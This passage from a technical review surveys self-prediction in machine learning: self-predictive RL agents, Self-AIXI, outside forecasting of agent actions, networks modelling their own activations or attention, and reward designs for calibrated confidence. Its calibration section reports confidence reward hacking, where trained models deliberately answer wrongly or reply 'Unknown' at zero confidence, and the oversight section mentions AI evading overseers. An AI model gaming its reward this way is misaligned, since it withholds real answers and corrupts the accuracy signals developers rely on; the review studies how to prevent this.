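Self-prediction of this kind is now common in agents, but whether it helps still depends on the task. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) found it crucial for learning in some environments and harmful in others. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) applies SPR to agents that learn from a continuous stream of experience, and keeps both the slowly updated target and the five-step predictions.

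Other recent methods take extra steps to keep the code informative. The agent in *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) predicts its next observation as well as its next code. An extra layer between the shared code and the self-prediction loss makes the loss constrain the code less. *R2R2* (2026) discourages different parts of the code from carrying the same information. In *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026), agents plan by comparing predicted codes with the code of a goal. The paper trains the code to contain the quantities that define success, and reports that training on other quantities did not raise the success rate.

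Researchers have also applied the method to language models, which normally learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add a small network that predicts the model's next hidden state from its current hidden state and the next token. They too put a stop-gradient on the target. They aim to make each hidden state a belief state, a summary of the text so far that contains everything needed to predict what follows. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) uses the same loss and discards the small network after training, so the finished model generates text as usual.

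*Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) separates three kinds of error: in predicting the next token, in predicting the next hidden state from real text, and in predicting a long series of hidden states, each from the previous prediction. A model can have a low loss on the second and still do badly on the other two.

### Predicting actions instead of states

SPR's transition model receives the agent's actions as an input, so it learns to predict what will happen after an action, such as moving left, but not which action the agent will take. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) describes a theoretical agent that does predict its own actions.

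Their starting point is AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every environment a computer program could describe, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and searches through all possible plans. No real computer can run it. The new agent, Self-AIXI, replaces the search with a prediction of its own behaviour. It considers many possible policies and gives more weight to those that fit what it has done so far. For each action a, it then estimates

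Q(a) = expected future reward if it takes a now and afterwards acts as it predicts it will

The agent takes the action with the highest value. By its own estimate, this action is at least as good as the one it predicted it would take. The choice becomes new evidence about its behaviour, so its next prediction starts from a slightly better policy.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI on average, provided that the agent's own policy is among those it considers and that its estimates are not much worse after unusual actions than after its normal ones. They conjecture that the second condition usually holds. In experiments with simplified versions that a computer can run, Self-AIXI beat AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

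*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that Self-AIXI does not always converge to AIXI. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) calls the assumptions behind the original result unjustified and repairs the result by making the agent occasionally act at random.

Random actions can help an agent discover that its predictions about itself are wrong. Suppose an agent can take 6 points now or enter a corridor that leads to two doors, one worth 10 points and the other worth nothing. It knows which door is which, but predicts that it would choose the 10-point door only half the time. The corridor therefore seems to be worth 5 points, so the agent takes the 6. If it reached the doors, it would compare them and choose the 10, but it never goes there, so it never learns that its prediction was wrong. An occasional random step into the corridor would correct the mistake. The workers that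 Oka and colleagues studied avoid this problem because they compare whole plans, including what they would do later.

### Predicting an agent from outside

A supervisor may want to predict an agent's actions without relying on the agent's own predictions. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2024) trained separate networks to do this and tested which kinds of information from inside the agents helped. The agents played Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. A forecast counted as correct only if it got all of the next five actions right.

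One of the agents, MuZero, plans by simulating sequences of moves before it acts. The forecasting network was right 40% of the time when given only the current position and action, and 87% of the time when also given the sequence that MuZero had explored most often. That sequence was an imperfect guide because MuZero plans again after every move and may choose a different one. Thinker, an agent that learns how to plan, became similarly easier to predict.

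Two other agents had no explicit plan to read, so Chung and colleagues gave the forecasting network the agents' activations, the numbers inside their neural networks. This improved the forecasts only moderately. Running the agents in a learned simulation of the game and watching what they did worked much better. With a good simulation, the forecasts were even more accurate than those based on MuZero's plans. When the researchers made the simulations less accurate, plan-based forecasts of actions generally lost less accuracy. These results come from one game and four agents, so they are limited evidence about agents in general.

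The researchers also painted a random empty square blue, which had no effect on the game, and tried to predict whether the agent would step on it within five moves. For the two agents without explicit plans, seeing the activations did not improve these forecasts, probably because the agents had no reason to keep track of a square that didn't affect their reward. An agent's activations may therefore contain little information about side effects that don't affect its reward.

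## Networks that predict their own activations

Agents like those of Schwarzer and colleagues usually learn to predict their own codes with a stop-gradient on the target, which removes the reward for making the codes easier to predict. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, left that reward in place and measured its effect. They trained ordinary classifiers both to sort pictures or texts and to predict some of their own activations. They expected the networks to become simpler, because simple activations are easier to predict. If they did, self-prediction would be a form of regularisation, which discourages a network from becoming more complicated than its task requires.

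### The added task

A classifier's final layer normally produces one score for each category. Premakumar and colleagues widened this layer so that it also produced guesses at n of the network's own activations. If a is the list of activations and â the list of guesses, the loss is

total loss = w_c × classification loss + (w_s / n) × ‖â − a‖²

where ‖â − a‖² is the sum of the squared errors and w_s is the auxiliary weight. Both â and a depend on the network's weights, so training can lower the added loss by improving the guesses or by changing the activations.

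| Task | Network | Activations to predict | Auxiliary weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | One hidden layer of 64, 128, 256 or 512 units | Hidden layer | 1, 5, 10, 20, 50 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories) | ResNet-18, a standard image network, plus a hidden layer of 2,000 units | The extra hidden layer and its input | 0.5, 1, 2 |
| IMDB (positive and negative film reviews) | Word embeddings and a hidden layer of 128 units | Hidden layer | 100, 500 |

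The researchers trained each version ten times and compared it with the same network without the added task. Before measuring complexity, they removed the extra outputs so that both networks had the same structure.

### Two measures of complexity

One measure was the spread (standard deviation) of the weights in the final layer. If many of these weights are close to zero, many of that layer's inputs barely affect the output, so the network uses fewer of its parts than its size suggests.

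One weakness of this measure is that doubling every activation in the hidden layer and halving every output weight halves the spread without changing the category scores. The added loss tends to make activations smaller, not larger, so this rescaling can't explain the results by itself. But small activations slow the training of the output weights, because each update to a weight is proportional to the activation it multiplies. Some of the narrowing could come from this slower learning.

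The other measure, the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), is roughly a count of the parameters that matter. For example, a model might have two weights, u and v. If its loss is u² + v², both weights must stay near zero to keep the loss low, and the area in which the loss is below a small number ε is proportional to ε. If the loss is u², v can take any value, and the area is proportional to ε^½. The RLCT is the exponent of ε, so it is 1 in the first case and ½ in the second. A lower RLCT means more of the weights can change without affecting the result.

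Researchers can rarely calculate the RLCT of a neural network exactly, so Premakumar and colleagues estimated it by moving the trained weights in random steps and recording how much the classification loss rose. They chose the step size and the strength of the pull toward the starting weights partly by looking at the loss curves. A standard check on the sampling gave lower values than expected, which they attribute to keeping the step size constant.

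The estimate also assumes that the trained weights are at a low point of the classification loss. A network trained on two losses may have settled elsewhere, and its classification loss can then fall as the weights move, which makes the estimated RLCT too low. Premakumar and colleagues saw this in networks trained with too much emphasis on self-prediction. This error would bias the results towards their hypothesis, although it probably matters less for networks that classified as well as the originals.

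### Simpler networks, with little change in accuracy

Self-prediction lowered both measures on all three tasks. Premakumar and colleagues plot the reductions without giving numbers, so they mainly show the direction of the effect and how it changes with the auxiliary weight. The RLCT fell further with each increase in the auxiliary weight on all three tasks, except in some small MNIST networks. The spread of the output weights usually also narrowed as the auxiliary weight increased, but not consistently on CIFAR-10.

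Accuracy on new examples changed little in most cases. The MNIST networks stayed close to 100%, and the CIFAR-10 networks did not improve. The IMDB networks improved slightly, especially with an auxiliary weight of 500. But MNIST networks with 64 or 128 hidden units often failed to learn the digits when the auxiliary weight was 20 or 50, and their RLCT estimates were meaningless. The added task was probably strong enough to interfere with the classification loss. That loss normally prevents the total collapse that can affect game-playing agents.

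In a summary of the work, Premakumar and colleagues say they did not test the networks on data unlike the training data. Such a test would show whether the simpler networks had learned more general rules. They also report how well the networks classified but not how well the networks predicted themselves, so readers can't compare the reduction in complexity with any gain in self-prediction.

### Why not just copy the activations?

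In the MNIST and IMDB networks, the final layer receives exactly the activations that it has to predict. It could pass them straight through and get a perfect score without simplifying anything. (In the CIFAR-10 network, some of the targets are one layer further back, so the final layer would have to reconstruct them.)

A network with one hidden unit shows how copying and simplifying compete. Let its activation be a and its guess w × a. The added loss is

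(1 − w)² a²

If w is 0 and a is 2, the loss is 4. Training can reduce it to 1 by halving the activation or by raising w to 0.5. Once w reaches 0.9, the loss pushes the activation towards zero only 1% as hard as it did at the start. At w = 1 the copying is perfect, and the loss no longer pushes the network to simplify.

*Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, a LessWrong post by members of the team, discusses the objection. It writes the network's guesses about its activations a as Wa + b, where W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. Perfect copying would make W equal to the identity matrix I, which leaves every list of numbers unchanged. The post reports that W moved towards I during training but that the difference E = W − I did not approach zero. It also reports similar benefits when the network predicted earlier layers.

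A reader asked why training would stop short of a perfect solution, since the weights that produce the guesses are separate from those that produce the category scores. The team replied that gradient descent finds local optima, which are better than nearby solutions but not the best overall, and that the two tasks interact. This is only partly convincing, because if the activations stay fixed, finding W is ordinary linear regression, which has no inferior local optima. The tasks do interact through the shared activations, but nothing about classifying digits prevents the weights that produce the guesses from copying the activations.

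Slow learning is a simpler explanation. With b set to zero, the gradient for W is 2EAAᵀ, where A contains the activations for many examples. This gradient is small for patterns of activation that are weak or rare, so the network learns to copy them slowly. If a hidden unit is 0 for every picture, the weights that multiply it get no gradient and can stay far from their values in the identity matrix without causing any prediction error. A nonzero E therefore doesn't show that the network failed to copy its activations. The size of the actual error, Ea + b, would be more informative.

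### Would an ordinary penalty do the same?

Another objection in the discussion is that the network might always guess zero while training shrinks its activations until that guess is nearly right. The network would then have learned nothing about itself. An activation penalty, a standard technique that adds ‖a‖² to the loss, could produce the same result. The reader who raised this objection suggested training the same networks with such a penalty and comparing their complexity.

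The team had distinguished self-prediction from weight decay, which shrinks all weights regardless of the data. But an activation penalty depends on the data, as self-prediction does. They accepted that the two are similar, since their loss can be written as ‖Ea + b‖², which is an activation penalty when E = −I and b = 0. They argued that self-prediction still differs because its gradient depends on how the activations vary together and because the weights and activations change at the same time.

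The cited gradient, 2EAAᵀ, is for the prediction weights. Self-prediction affects the rest of the network through the gradient for the activations, which is 2EᵀEa when b is zero. For an activation penalty, that gradient is 2a. At any moment, then, self-prediction acts on the network like an activation penalty that is stronger in some directions than in others. Its strength in each direction changes over time because E changes as the network learns to copy. This may make self-prediction a more selective regulariser, but it doesn't show that the network became simpler because it knew about itself.

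The team called the proposed comparison a great idea and said they would run it, but the 2024 paper doesn't include it. Another useful comparison would be to put a stop-gradient on a, because the network would still learn to predict its activations but the loss would no longer push them towards the predictions. In the one-unit example, the loss would then make the activation larger whenever w was between 0 and 1. If complexity still fell in real networks, the cause would have to be something other than the pressure to be easy to predict.

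### Networks that predict their own attention

Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist and co-author of the classifier study, has proposed that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, called an attention schema, much as it keeps a model of the body's position. In his theory, people use this schema to control their own attention and to understand what others are attending to.

In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) tested whether something similar helps neural networks understand one another. They trained networks to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. Each network divided the picture into 256 patches and used the attention mechanism of a transformer, the design behind most language models, to score how much each patch should influence the processing of the others.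 Some networks also had an attention schema, meaning they learned to predict their own attention scores. This task made up 5% of their training objective.

The researchers then recorded the attention scores of one network, the sender, and made a shuffled copy of each recording. A second network, the receiver, learned to tell the real recordings from the shuffled ones. Only its final layers could change during this training, so it had to rely largely on what it had learned before. Random guessing would be right half the time.

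| | Receiver with schema | Receiver without schema |
|---|---|---|
| Sender with schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Sender without schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

Giving the sender a schema raised accuracy by an average of 22 percentage points. Giving the receiver one raised it by about 10 points if the sender also had a schema, but by less than 2 if the sender had none, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment therefore supports the claim that self-modelling networks are easier to read much more strongly than the claim that they are better at reading others.

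But something other than self-prediction may have made the senders easier to read. The networks with a schema also had extra layers that set some of their attention scores to zero. Farrell and colleagues recorded these networks' scores after this step, but recorded the other networks' original scores. A pattern with many zeros might be easier to distinguish from a shuffled copy even if the network had never learned to predict it. Testing networks with the extra layers but without the prediction task would have separated the two effects.

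Farrell and colleagues tested whether the schema made networks better at learning new tasks in general. When they retrained the networks on a different pair of picture categories, those with a schema did no better. But they calculated that the test had only about an 11% chance of detecting a difference of the size they observed, so it doesn't rule out a general benefit.

In another experiment, two networks coloured a picture together. Each chose pixels without knowing what its partner was choosing that turn. They shared a reward that rose with every newly coloured pixel and fell when both chose the same one. Pairs in which both networks had a schema earned an average of 2.04, mixed pairs 1.91, and pairs without a schema 1.76. The average overlap fell only from 57.8 pixels to 54.5.

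In the mixed pairs, the network with a schema learned to colour few pixels, while its partner coloured more and more. Farrell and colleagues conclude that the network with a schema had become easier to predict but could not predict its partner well. A partner that colours little is also easier to avoid, whether or not it has a model of itself. The network resembles the commuter who makes her forecasts come true by no longer adapting to the weather, but here the simpler behaviour raised the shared reward.

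### Transformers in 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the classifier experiments or a repeat of them on a large transformer. Several related methods train transformers to predict their own hidden states, but with a stop-gradient on the targets. *LightMTP* (2026) adds a small network that predicts a transformer's hidden states at later positions in the text. The paper uses a stop-gradient because the targets come from the transformer being trained. It separately warns that the model could make the hidden states at all positions similar, which would make the task trivial.

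The closest evidence on simplicity comes from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. Teoh and colleagues trained transformers on the turn-by-turn routes of Manhattan taxis and measured the effective rank of the hidden states, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. Training the model to predict its next hidden state reduced the effective rank from 160.1 to 52.7 and made the model better at finding valid routes after unexpected detours (95% against 85%). The street map implied by the model's routes also contained fewer impossible streets.

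However, a model trained to predict several future turns, but not its hidden states, had an effective rank of 57.7 and handled detours equally well. Much of the simplification may come from predicting further ahead. The gains were also smaller in ordinary language. The best self-predicting model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 59.2% on a set of multiple-choice tests, compared with 58.8% for a standard model, but was slightly worse at predicting the next word.

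*Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (2025) builds an attention schema into transformers, mainly to help them manage their attention across several tasks and learn in fewer rounds of training.

*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) cites the classifier study but sets a harder task. The system predicts what would happen if some of its parts were damaged or replaced, rather than predicting its current activations. Copying activations would not help, because the test covers changes that the system has not tried. In an artificial network with 24 components, trying 56 changes to pairs of components instead of 4 cut the average prediction error from 0.0335 to 0.0148. The system could recognise parts that served as backups for each other, but it did badly on parts whose effects depended on working together. Using its predictions to choose repairs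 worked better than ignoring them, but not significantly better than a simpler method based directly on the recorded results.

### Are simpler networks easier to oversee?

The LessWrong post proposes that networks trained to model themselves become easier for others, including human overseers, to model, and suggests that simpler models may be easier to interpret. A later position paper in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness* (Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues, 2026) credits Premakumar and colleagues with demonstrating that such models predict others better and become more predictable to them, but the classifier study only proposed this. Farrell and colleagues tested it with other networks as the observers. Their main test was whether a receiver could recognise shuffled attention scores, which it can do without identifying what the sender is attending to or why. No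 person tried to understand the networks in either study.

A network with simple activations can also do something its developers would not want. Suppose a content filter blocks every post from one region because that shortcut worked on its training data. A single activation that represents the region would be easy to predict, but an overseer would still have to find out what it represents and how the filter uses it. The shortcut may even be simpler than the intended rule, so pressure towards simplicity could favour it.

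Simplification may also remove information that an overseer needs. An agent's activations may already contain little about side effects that don't affect its reward, as with the agents that Chung and colleagues studied. Penalising activations that are hard to predict adds pressure to discard details that don't matter for a network's main task, even if they matter to people. None of this has been tested in the classifiers, which have no goals and take no actions.

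The post acknowledges that its networks were small and its tasks simple, and warns that greater self-awareness might help a capable system manipulate its users. Farrell and colleagues add that being easy to understand is probably a disadvantage in competition. Unlike a digit classifier, an AI system trying to evade its overseers would therefore have a reason to resist becoming easier to read.

There is some evidence that useful computation in language models is hard to predict. In *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction*, Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2025) added a layer that compresses a model's hidden states and predicts each compressed state from the earlier ones. In small models trained with this layer, the states were easy to predict when the model recited memorised sequences or read random noise, and hard to predict when it had to work out the rules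 of an unfamiliar artificial language. The researchers also added the layer to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model without changing the model's own weights. When this model solved mathematical problems step by step, solutions with less predictable hidden states were more likely to be correct. Strong pressure to be predictable might therefore discourage the computation that hard problems require. However, the small models' hidden states remained less predictable where the task required it, even though training penalised unpredictability.

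## Rewarding a model for knowing how likely it is to be right

When a language model states how likely its answer is to be right, it makes a prediction about itself that people can use directly. A doctor knows to check an answer about a drug interaction if the model gives it a 60% chance of being right, but these estimates don't help if the model claims 99% for everything. Much of the work on this ability builds on Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who asked models whether an answer was true or false and measured their confidence by the probability they assigned to each reply.

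More recent methods train a model to state its confidence as a number, and reward it when the number is accurate. But the model also chooses the answer, so it can make its own forecast come true. The easiest way is to give an answer that is sure to be wrong and report zero confidence in it.

### Why rewarding only correct answers leads to overconfidence

Developers often train models to reason by giving them questions with known answers. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and receives a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This works like an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. A student with a 10% chance of getting a one-mark question right should still guess, because a guess earns 0.1 marks on average and a blank earns none.

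The reward also doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence. A lucky guess presented as certain gets the same reward as a careful derivation, so training never corrects overconfidence.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA. These questions require combining facts from two paragraphs mixed in with irrelevant ones. After training with the correctness reward, the model answered 63.0% of test questions correctly but almost always gave a confidence of at least 90%.

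To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence. In each group they compared the average confidence with the share of right answers, then averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The calibration error was 0.37, the same as for a model that is right 63% of the time and always claims to be certain.

The model was overconfident before this training, with an accuracy of 39.7% and a calibration error of 0.53. The correctness reward reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA because more answers were right. On six tests of other kinds, accuracy barely changed, and the calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

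### Adding a penalty for inaccurate confidence

Damani and colleagues propose a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

reward = y − (q − y)²

A right answer given with 80% confidence earns 0.96, and a wrong one given with the same confidence costs 0.64.

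They prove that the average reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and honestly states its chance of being right. Call that chance c. The expected Brier score is (q − c)² + c(1 − c), so

expected reward = c − (q − c)² − c(1 − c) = c² − (q − c)²

For any particular answer, c is fixed, so the best confidence to state is q = c. The expected reward is then c², which increases with c, so the best answer is the one most likely to be right.

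The reward for correctness is just large enough to outweigh the incentive to be predictably wrong, and the margin is small on hard questions. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. With the correctness reward alone, either improvement would add 0.1.

### How well it worked

Damani and colleagues trained one set of models on HotpotQA and another on mathematics problems. They tested each set on questions like those in its training data and on other kinds of questions. Each cell gives the accuracy, followed by the calibration error.

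| Training and test questions | Before training | Correctness reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, tested on HotpotQA | 39.7%, 0.53 | 63.0%, 0.37 | 62.1%, 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, tested on six other datasets | 53.3%, 0.40 | 53.9%, 0.46 | 56.2%, 0.21 |
| Mathematics, tested on mathematics | 56.1%, 0.39 | 72.9%, 0.26 | 72.7%, 0.10 |
| Mathematics, tested on five other datasets | 47.8%, 0.45 | 52.5%, 0.49 | 50.9%, 0.25 |

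RLCR greatly reduced the calibration error with little loss of accuracy. Part of the improvement carried over to unfamiliar questions, but the error there was still large, at 0.21. When the model gave several contradictory answers to the same unfamiliar question, its confidences in them often added up to more than 100%.

The figure of 0.03 also makes the model look better informed than it is. A model that gave every HotpotQA answer a confidence of 62% would be almost perfectly calibrated, like the forecaster who always announces the yearly average. Its Brier score would be about 0.24, only slightly worse than RLCR's 0.21. When a right answer and a wrong one are picked at random, the RLCR model gave the right one more confidence about 69% of the time, compared with 50%, or chance, for the model trained only on correctness.

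The RLCR model was somewhat better calibrated when it wrote an analysis of its uncertainty. Without this step, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the step to the model trained only on correctness lowered that model's error from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the benefit came from the reward.

Damani and colleagues also trained a separate model of the same size to judge the correctness-trained model's answers. This separate model did nearly as well on HotpotQA, with an error of 0.07, and slightly worse on the other datasets, with an error of 0.24 compared with 0.21. An outside model with the same training data can therefore produce confidence estimates of similar quality, but this requires running two large models.

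The size of the improvement depended on the model. With OLMo-2-7B, another open model, RLCR reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.38 to 0.09. With the newer Qwen3-8B, the error fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

Before training one variant on mathematics with RLCR, the researchers showed it 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis. On other subjects, this variant often found the right answer in its reasoning but then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Its accuracy on those subjects was 43.8%, and telling it not to put numbers where they didn't belong raised this to 49.8%.

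### When a wrong answer pays better

Developers who care a lot about calibration might give the confidence penalty more weight. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that this can lead models to answer wrongly on purpose, which they call confidence reward hacking.

With a weight k on the penalty, the reward is y − k(q − y)². If the model states its confidence honestly, the expected reward is

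c − kc(1 − c)

When k is 1, this equals c² and is never negative. When k is 2, it equals c(2c − 1), which is negative when c is between 0 and one half. On these questions, a deliberately wrong answer given with a confidence of 0 scores higher than an honest attempt does on average, because it always scores 0.

Suppose the model has a 30% chance of answering correctly:

| Outcome | Reward when k = 1 | Reward when k = 2 |
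|---|---|---|
| Right answer, 30% confidence | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Wrong answer, 30% confidence | −0.09 | −0.18 |
| Average for an honest attempt | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| Deliberately wrong answer, 0% confidence | 0 | 0 |

If the model happens to reply "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, that reply gets more reward than its honest attempts do on average, so training makes it more common. This can happen without the model working this out or planning to exploit it. In general, giving up gets more reward whenever c is below 1 − 1/k. With a weight of 4, that covers every question the model has less than a 75% chance of answering correctly.

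### Why the logarithmic score has the same fault

The logarithmic score is also proper, and developers can add it to a correctness reward in the same way. A model that states confidence q earns 1 + ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. With a 30% chance of success, an honest attempt earns −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near 0 earns almost 0. Tan and colleagues calculate that the deliberately wrong answer earns more on average whenever the chance of success is below about 65%.

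A larger bonus for correctness makes the problem smaller but can't remove it. With a bonus of B, the expected reward for an honest attempt changes with c at the rate

B + ln(c / (1 − c))

As c approaches 0, the logarithm falls without limit, so it eventually outweighs any fixed bonus. A bonus of 5 limits the problem to questions on which the model has less than about a 2% chance of being right. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, so a fixed bonus is enough to balance it.

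### Models that learned to give up

Tan and colleagues tested these predictions mainly on a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters. When they rewarded it only for accurate confidence, with either the Brier or the logarithmic score, its accuracy fell to almost zero on every dataset. Damani and colleagues had seen the same thing in a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to answer HotpotQA questions. That model began giving empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which received a perfect Brier score.

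They avoided the collapse by training only the analysis and confidence parts of the response. The reward then had no direct influence on the answer, which amounts to removing the behaviour gradient. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the calibration error was 0.08. But the model's confidence was only slightly higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so it had learned little more than its average accuracy.

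Adding a reward for correctness did not always prevent the problem. Tan and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Questions | Correctness only | Brier, weight 1 | Brier, weight 2 | Logarithmic, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath, easy | 95.4% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 93.9% |
| BigMath, hard | 32.3% | 31.2% | 31.9% | 27.5% |
| DeepMath, easy | 53.1% | 51.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepMath, hard | 41.9% | 39.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
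| Modified HotpotQA, easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 20.2% |
| Modified HotpotQA, medium | 42.5% | 41.8% | 23.2% | 6.2% |
| Modified HotpotQA, hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% | 2.0% |

In modified HotpotQA, easy questions come with both paragraphs needed to answer them, medium questions with one, and hard questions with neither. With a Brier weight of 2, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on the easy questions and more than half on the hard ones. By the end, models trained with these faulty rewards sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

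What the model can tell about a question in advance may explain why training caused a collapse on DeepMath but almost no harm on BigMath, both collections of mathematics problems. If the model can't tell which problems it will solve, its chance on each one is its average accuracy. When trained only for correctness, it averaged roughly 45% on DeepMath, where giving up earns more reward than trying under both faulty rewards, and roughly 68% on BigMath, where it does so under neither. In modified HotpotQA, the missing paragraphs show which questions are hard, so the model can give up selectively. Tan and colleagues leave the question of when hacking occurs to future work.

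Damani and colleagues got mixed results with the logarithmic score. In an artificial task, a model saw up to five random draws and had to guess the next one from five possibilities. Trained with the logarithmic score, it soon gave an invalid answer and a confidence of 0 almost every time. Trained with the Brier score at weight 1, it kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time. A model trained on HotpotQA with the logarithmic score reached 59.5% accuracy and showed no sign of hacking. But their HotpotQA test questions came with both relevant paragraphs, so the test could have missed a model that gave up only when paragraphs were missing.

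Selective hacking is harder to notice than a collapse because, as Tan and colleagues point out, overall accuracy can rise during training even while a model learns to give up on some questions.

### Rewards that can't be gamed this way

Tan and colleagues work out which rewards are safe from this kind of hacking. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer given with confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. Both must be smooth functions that meet three conditions:

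- f′(q) / (q − 1) = g′(q) / q at every confidence between 0 and 1.
- As q rises, f never falls and g never rises.
- At the lowest confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one: f(0) ≥ g(0).

The equation and the rule about rising and falling rewards ensure that the model can't earn a higher expected reward by misstating its confidence. An honest model's expected reward is c f(c) + (1 − c) g(c). Its slope is f(c) − g(c), because the equation makes the other terms cancel. This gap is smallest at c = 0, so if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at zero confidence, it does at every confidence level. In that case, a better chance of success never lowers the expected reward.

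Developers can check a reward by confirming that, at confidence 0, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. With a Brier penalty of weight k, the right answer earns 1 − k and the wrong one earns 0, so k must be at most 1. The logarithmic score fails with any weight, because the reward for a right answer falls without limit as the confidence approaches 0. The correctness reward passes, but it gives the model no reason to state an honest confidence, because any confidence earns the same. If the reward for a right answer strictly rises with confidence and the reward for a wrong answer strictly falls, stating an honest confidence is the model's only best choice.

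A game shows why the Brier reward passes. Suppose an examiner secretly draws a threshold t between 0 and 1. If the model's stated confidence is below t, its answer doesn't count and it scores 0. Otherwise, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). With this penalty, an attempt breaks even on average when the chance of being right is exactly t. An honest model therefore takes only bets that favour it, and it can never gain by answering wrongly. If the examiner draws t with probability density 2(1 − t), which makes low thresholds more likely than high ones, the average reward is exactly the RLCR reward. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward meeting their conditions can be built from bets like these, plus fixed amounts for right and wrong answers.

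The logarithmic score can be repaired by limiting how extreme the stated confidence can be and giving the score less weight. In their experiments, Tan and colleagues counted the lowest confidence a model could state as 1/202, or about 0.5%, and reduced the weight of the logarithmic term to 1/ln 202, or about 0.19. The model then scored about as well as one trained only for correctness, including on DeepMath. With this weight, improving the chance of success raises the expected reward of a model that reports its confidence honestly whenever that chance is above 1/203. They suggest clipping confidences to between 1/203 and 202/203. Clipping alone would not have been enough, because with a weight of 1, improving the chance of success lowers the expected reward when that chance is below 27%.

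A reward that meets the conditions can still hurt accuracy, because the conditions describe the policy that receives the most reward, and training may not find that policy. One such reward, tested by Tan and colleagues, gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, which penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence. On easy DeepMath questions, the model trained with it was right 33.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for the model trained with the correctness reward. This may be because it gives very little reward for attempting hard questions. A model that has a 30% chance of success and reports that chance accurately receives 0.05 on average, compared with 0.09 under the RLCR reward and 0.3 under the correctness reward.

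### Adding confidence in the reasoning

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) found that RLCR reduced accuracy more in its experiments than Damani and colleagues had reported. Lee and Lee trained models on mathematics and tested them on six sets of problems, including difficult competition questions. Qwen2.5-7B reached 56.9% accuracy with the correctness reward and 54.8% with RLCR. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 59.5% and 52.1%.

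Their alternative asks the model for two numbers, its confidence q in the answer and its confidence r in the reasoning. It takes the RLCR reward and subtracts a further penalty:

- λ₁(q − r)² if the answer is right
- λ₂r² if the answer is wrong

The penalty for wrong answers discourages confidence in reasoning that led to a mistake, and the penalty for right answers keeps the two confidence levels close together. Nobody grades the reasoning during training.

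On six datasets outside mathematics, the Qwen2.5-7B model had a calibration error of 0.16, compared with 0.20 for RLCR and 0.50 for the correctness reward. Its accuracy was 47.3%, compared with 46.0% for RLCR and 47.6% for the correctness reward. The Llama model reached 56.7% accuracy on mathematics, recovering much of what RLCR had lost.

With the added penalty, a model no longer maximises its expected reward by stating its true chance of being right. Suppose both weights are 1 and the model has a 50% chance of being right. If it states 50% confidence in the answer, its best expected reward is 0.1875. If it states 40% for the answer and 20% for the reasoning, the expected reward rises to 0.2. This bias towards underconfidence may partly explain why the reward works well on unfamiliar questions, where models tend to be overconfident, but it could make a well-calibrated model worse. The model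 still has an incentive to answer correctly, at least when the two weights are equal, because the best expected reward rises with the chance of success.

Lee and Lee also tested the two penalties separately. Using only the penalty for wrong answers gave the lowest calibration error on the other datasets, 0.15. Using only the penalty for right answers gave an error of 0.21, about the same as RLCR's, but with slightly higher accuracy. This fits the idea that much of the improvement in calibration comes from pushing confidence down.

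### Training without an answer key

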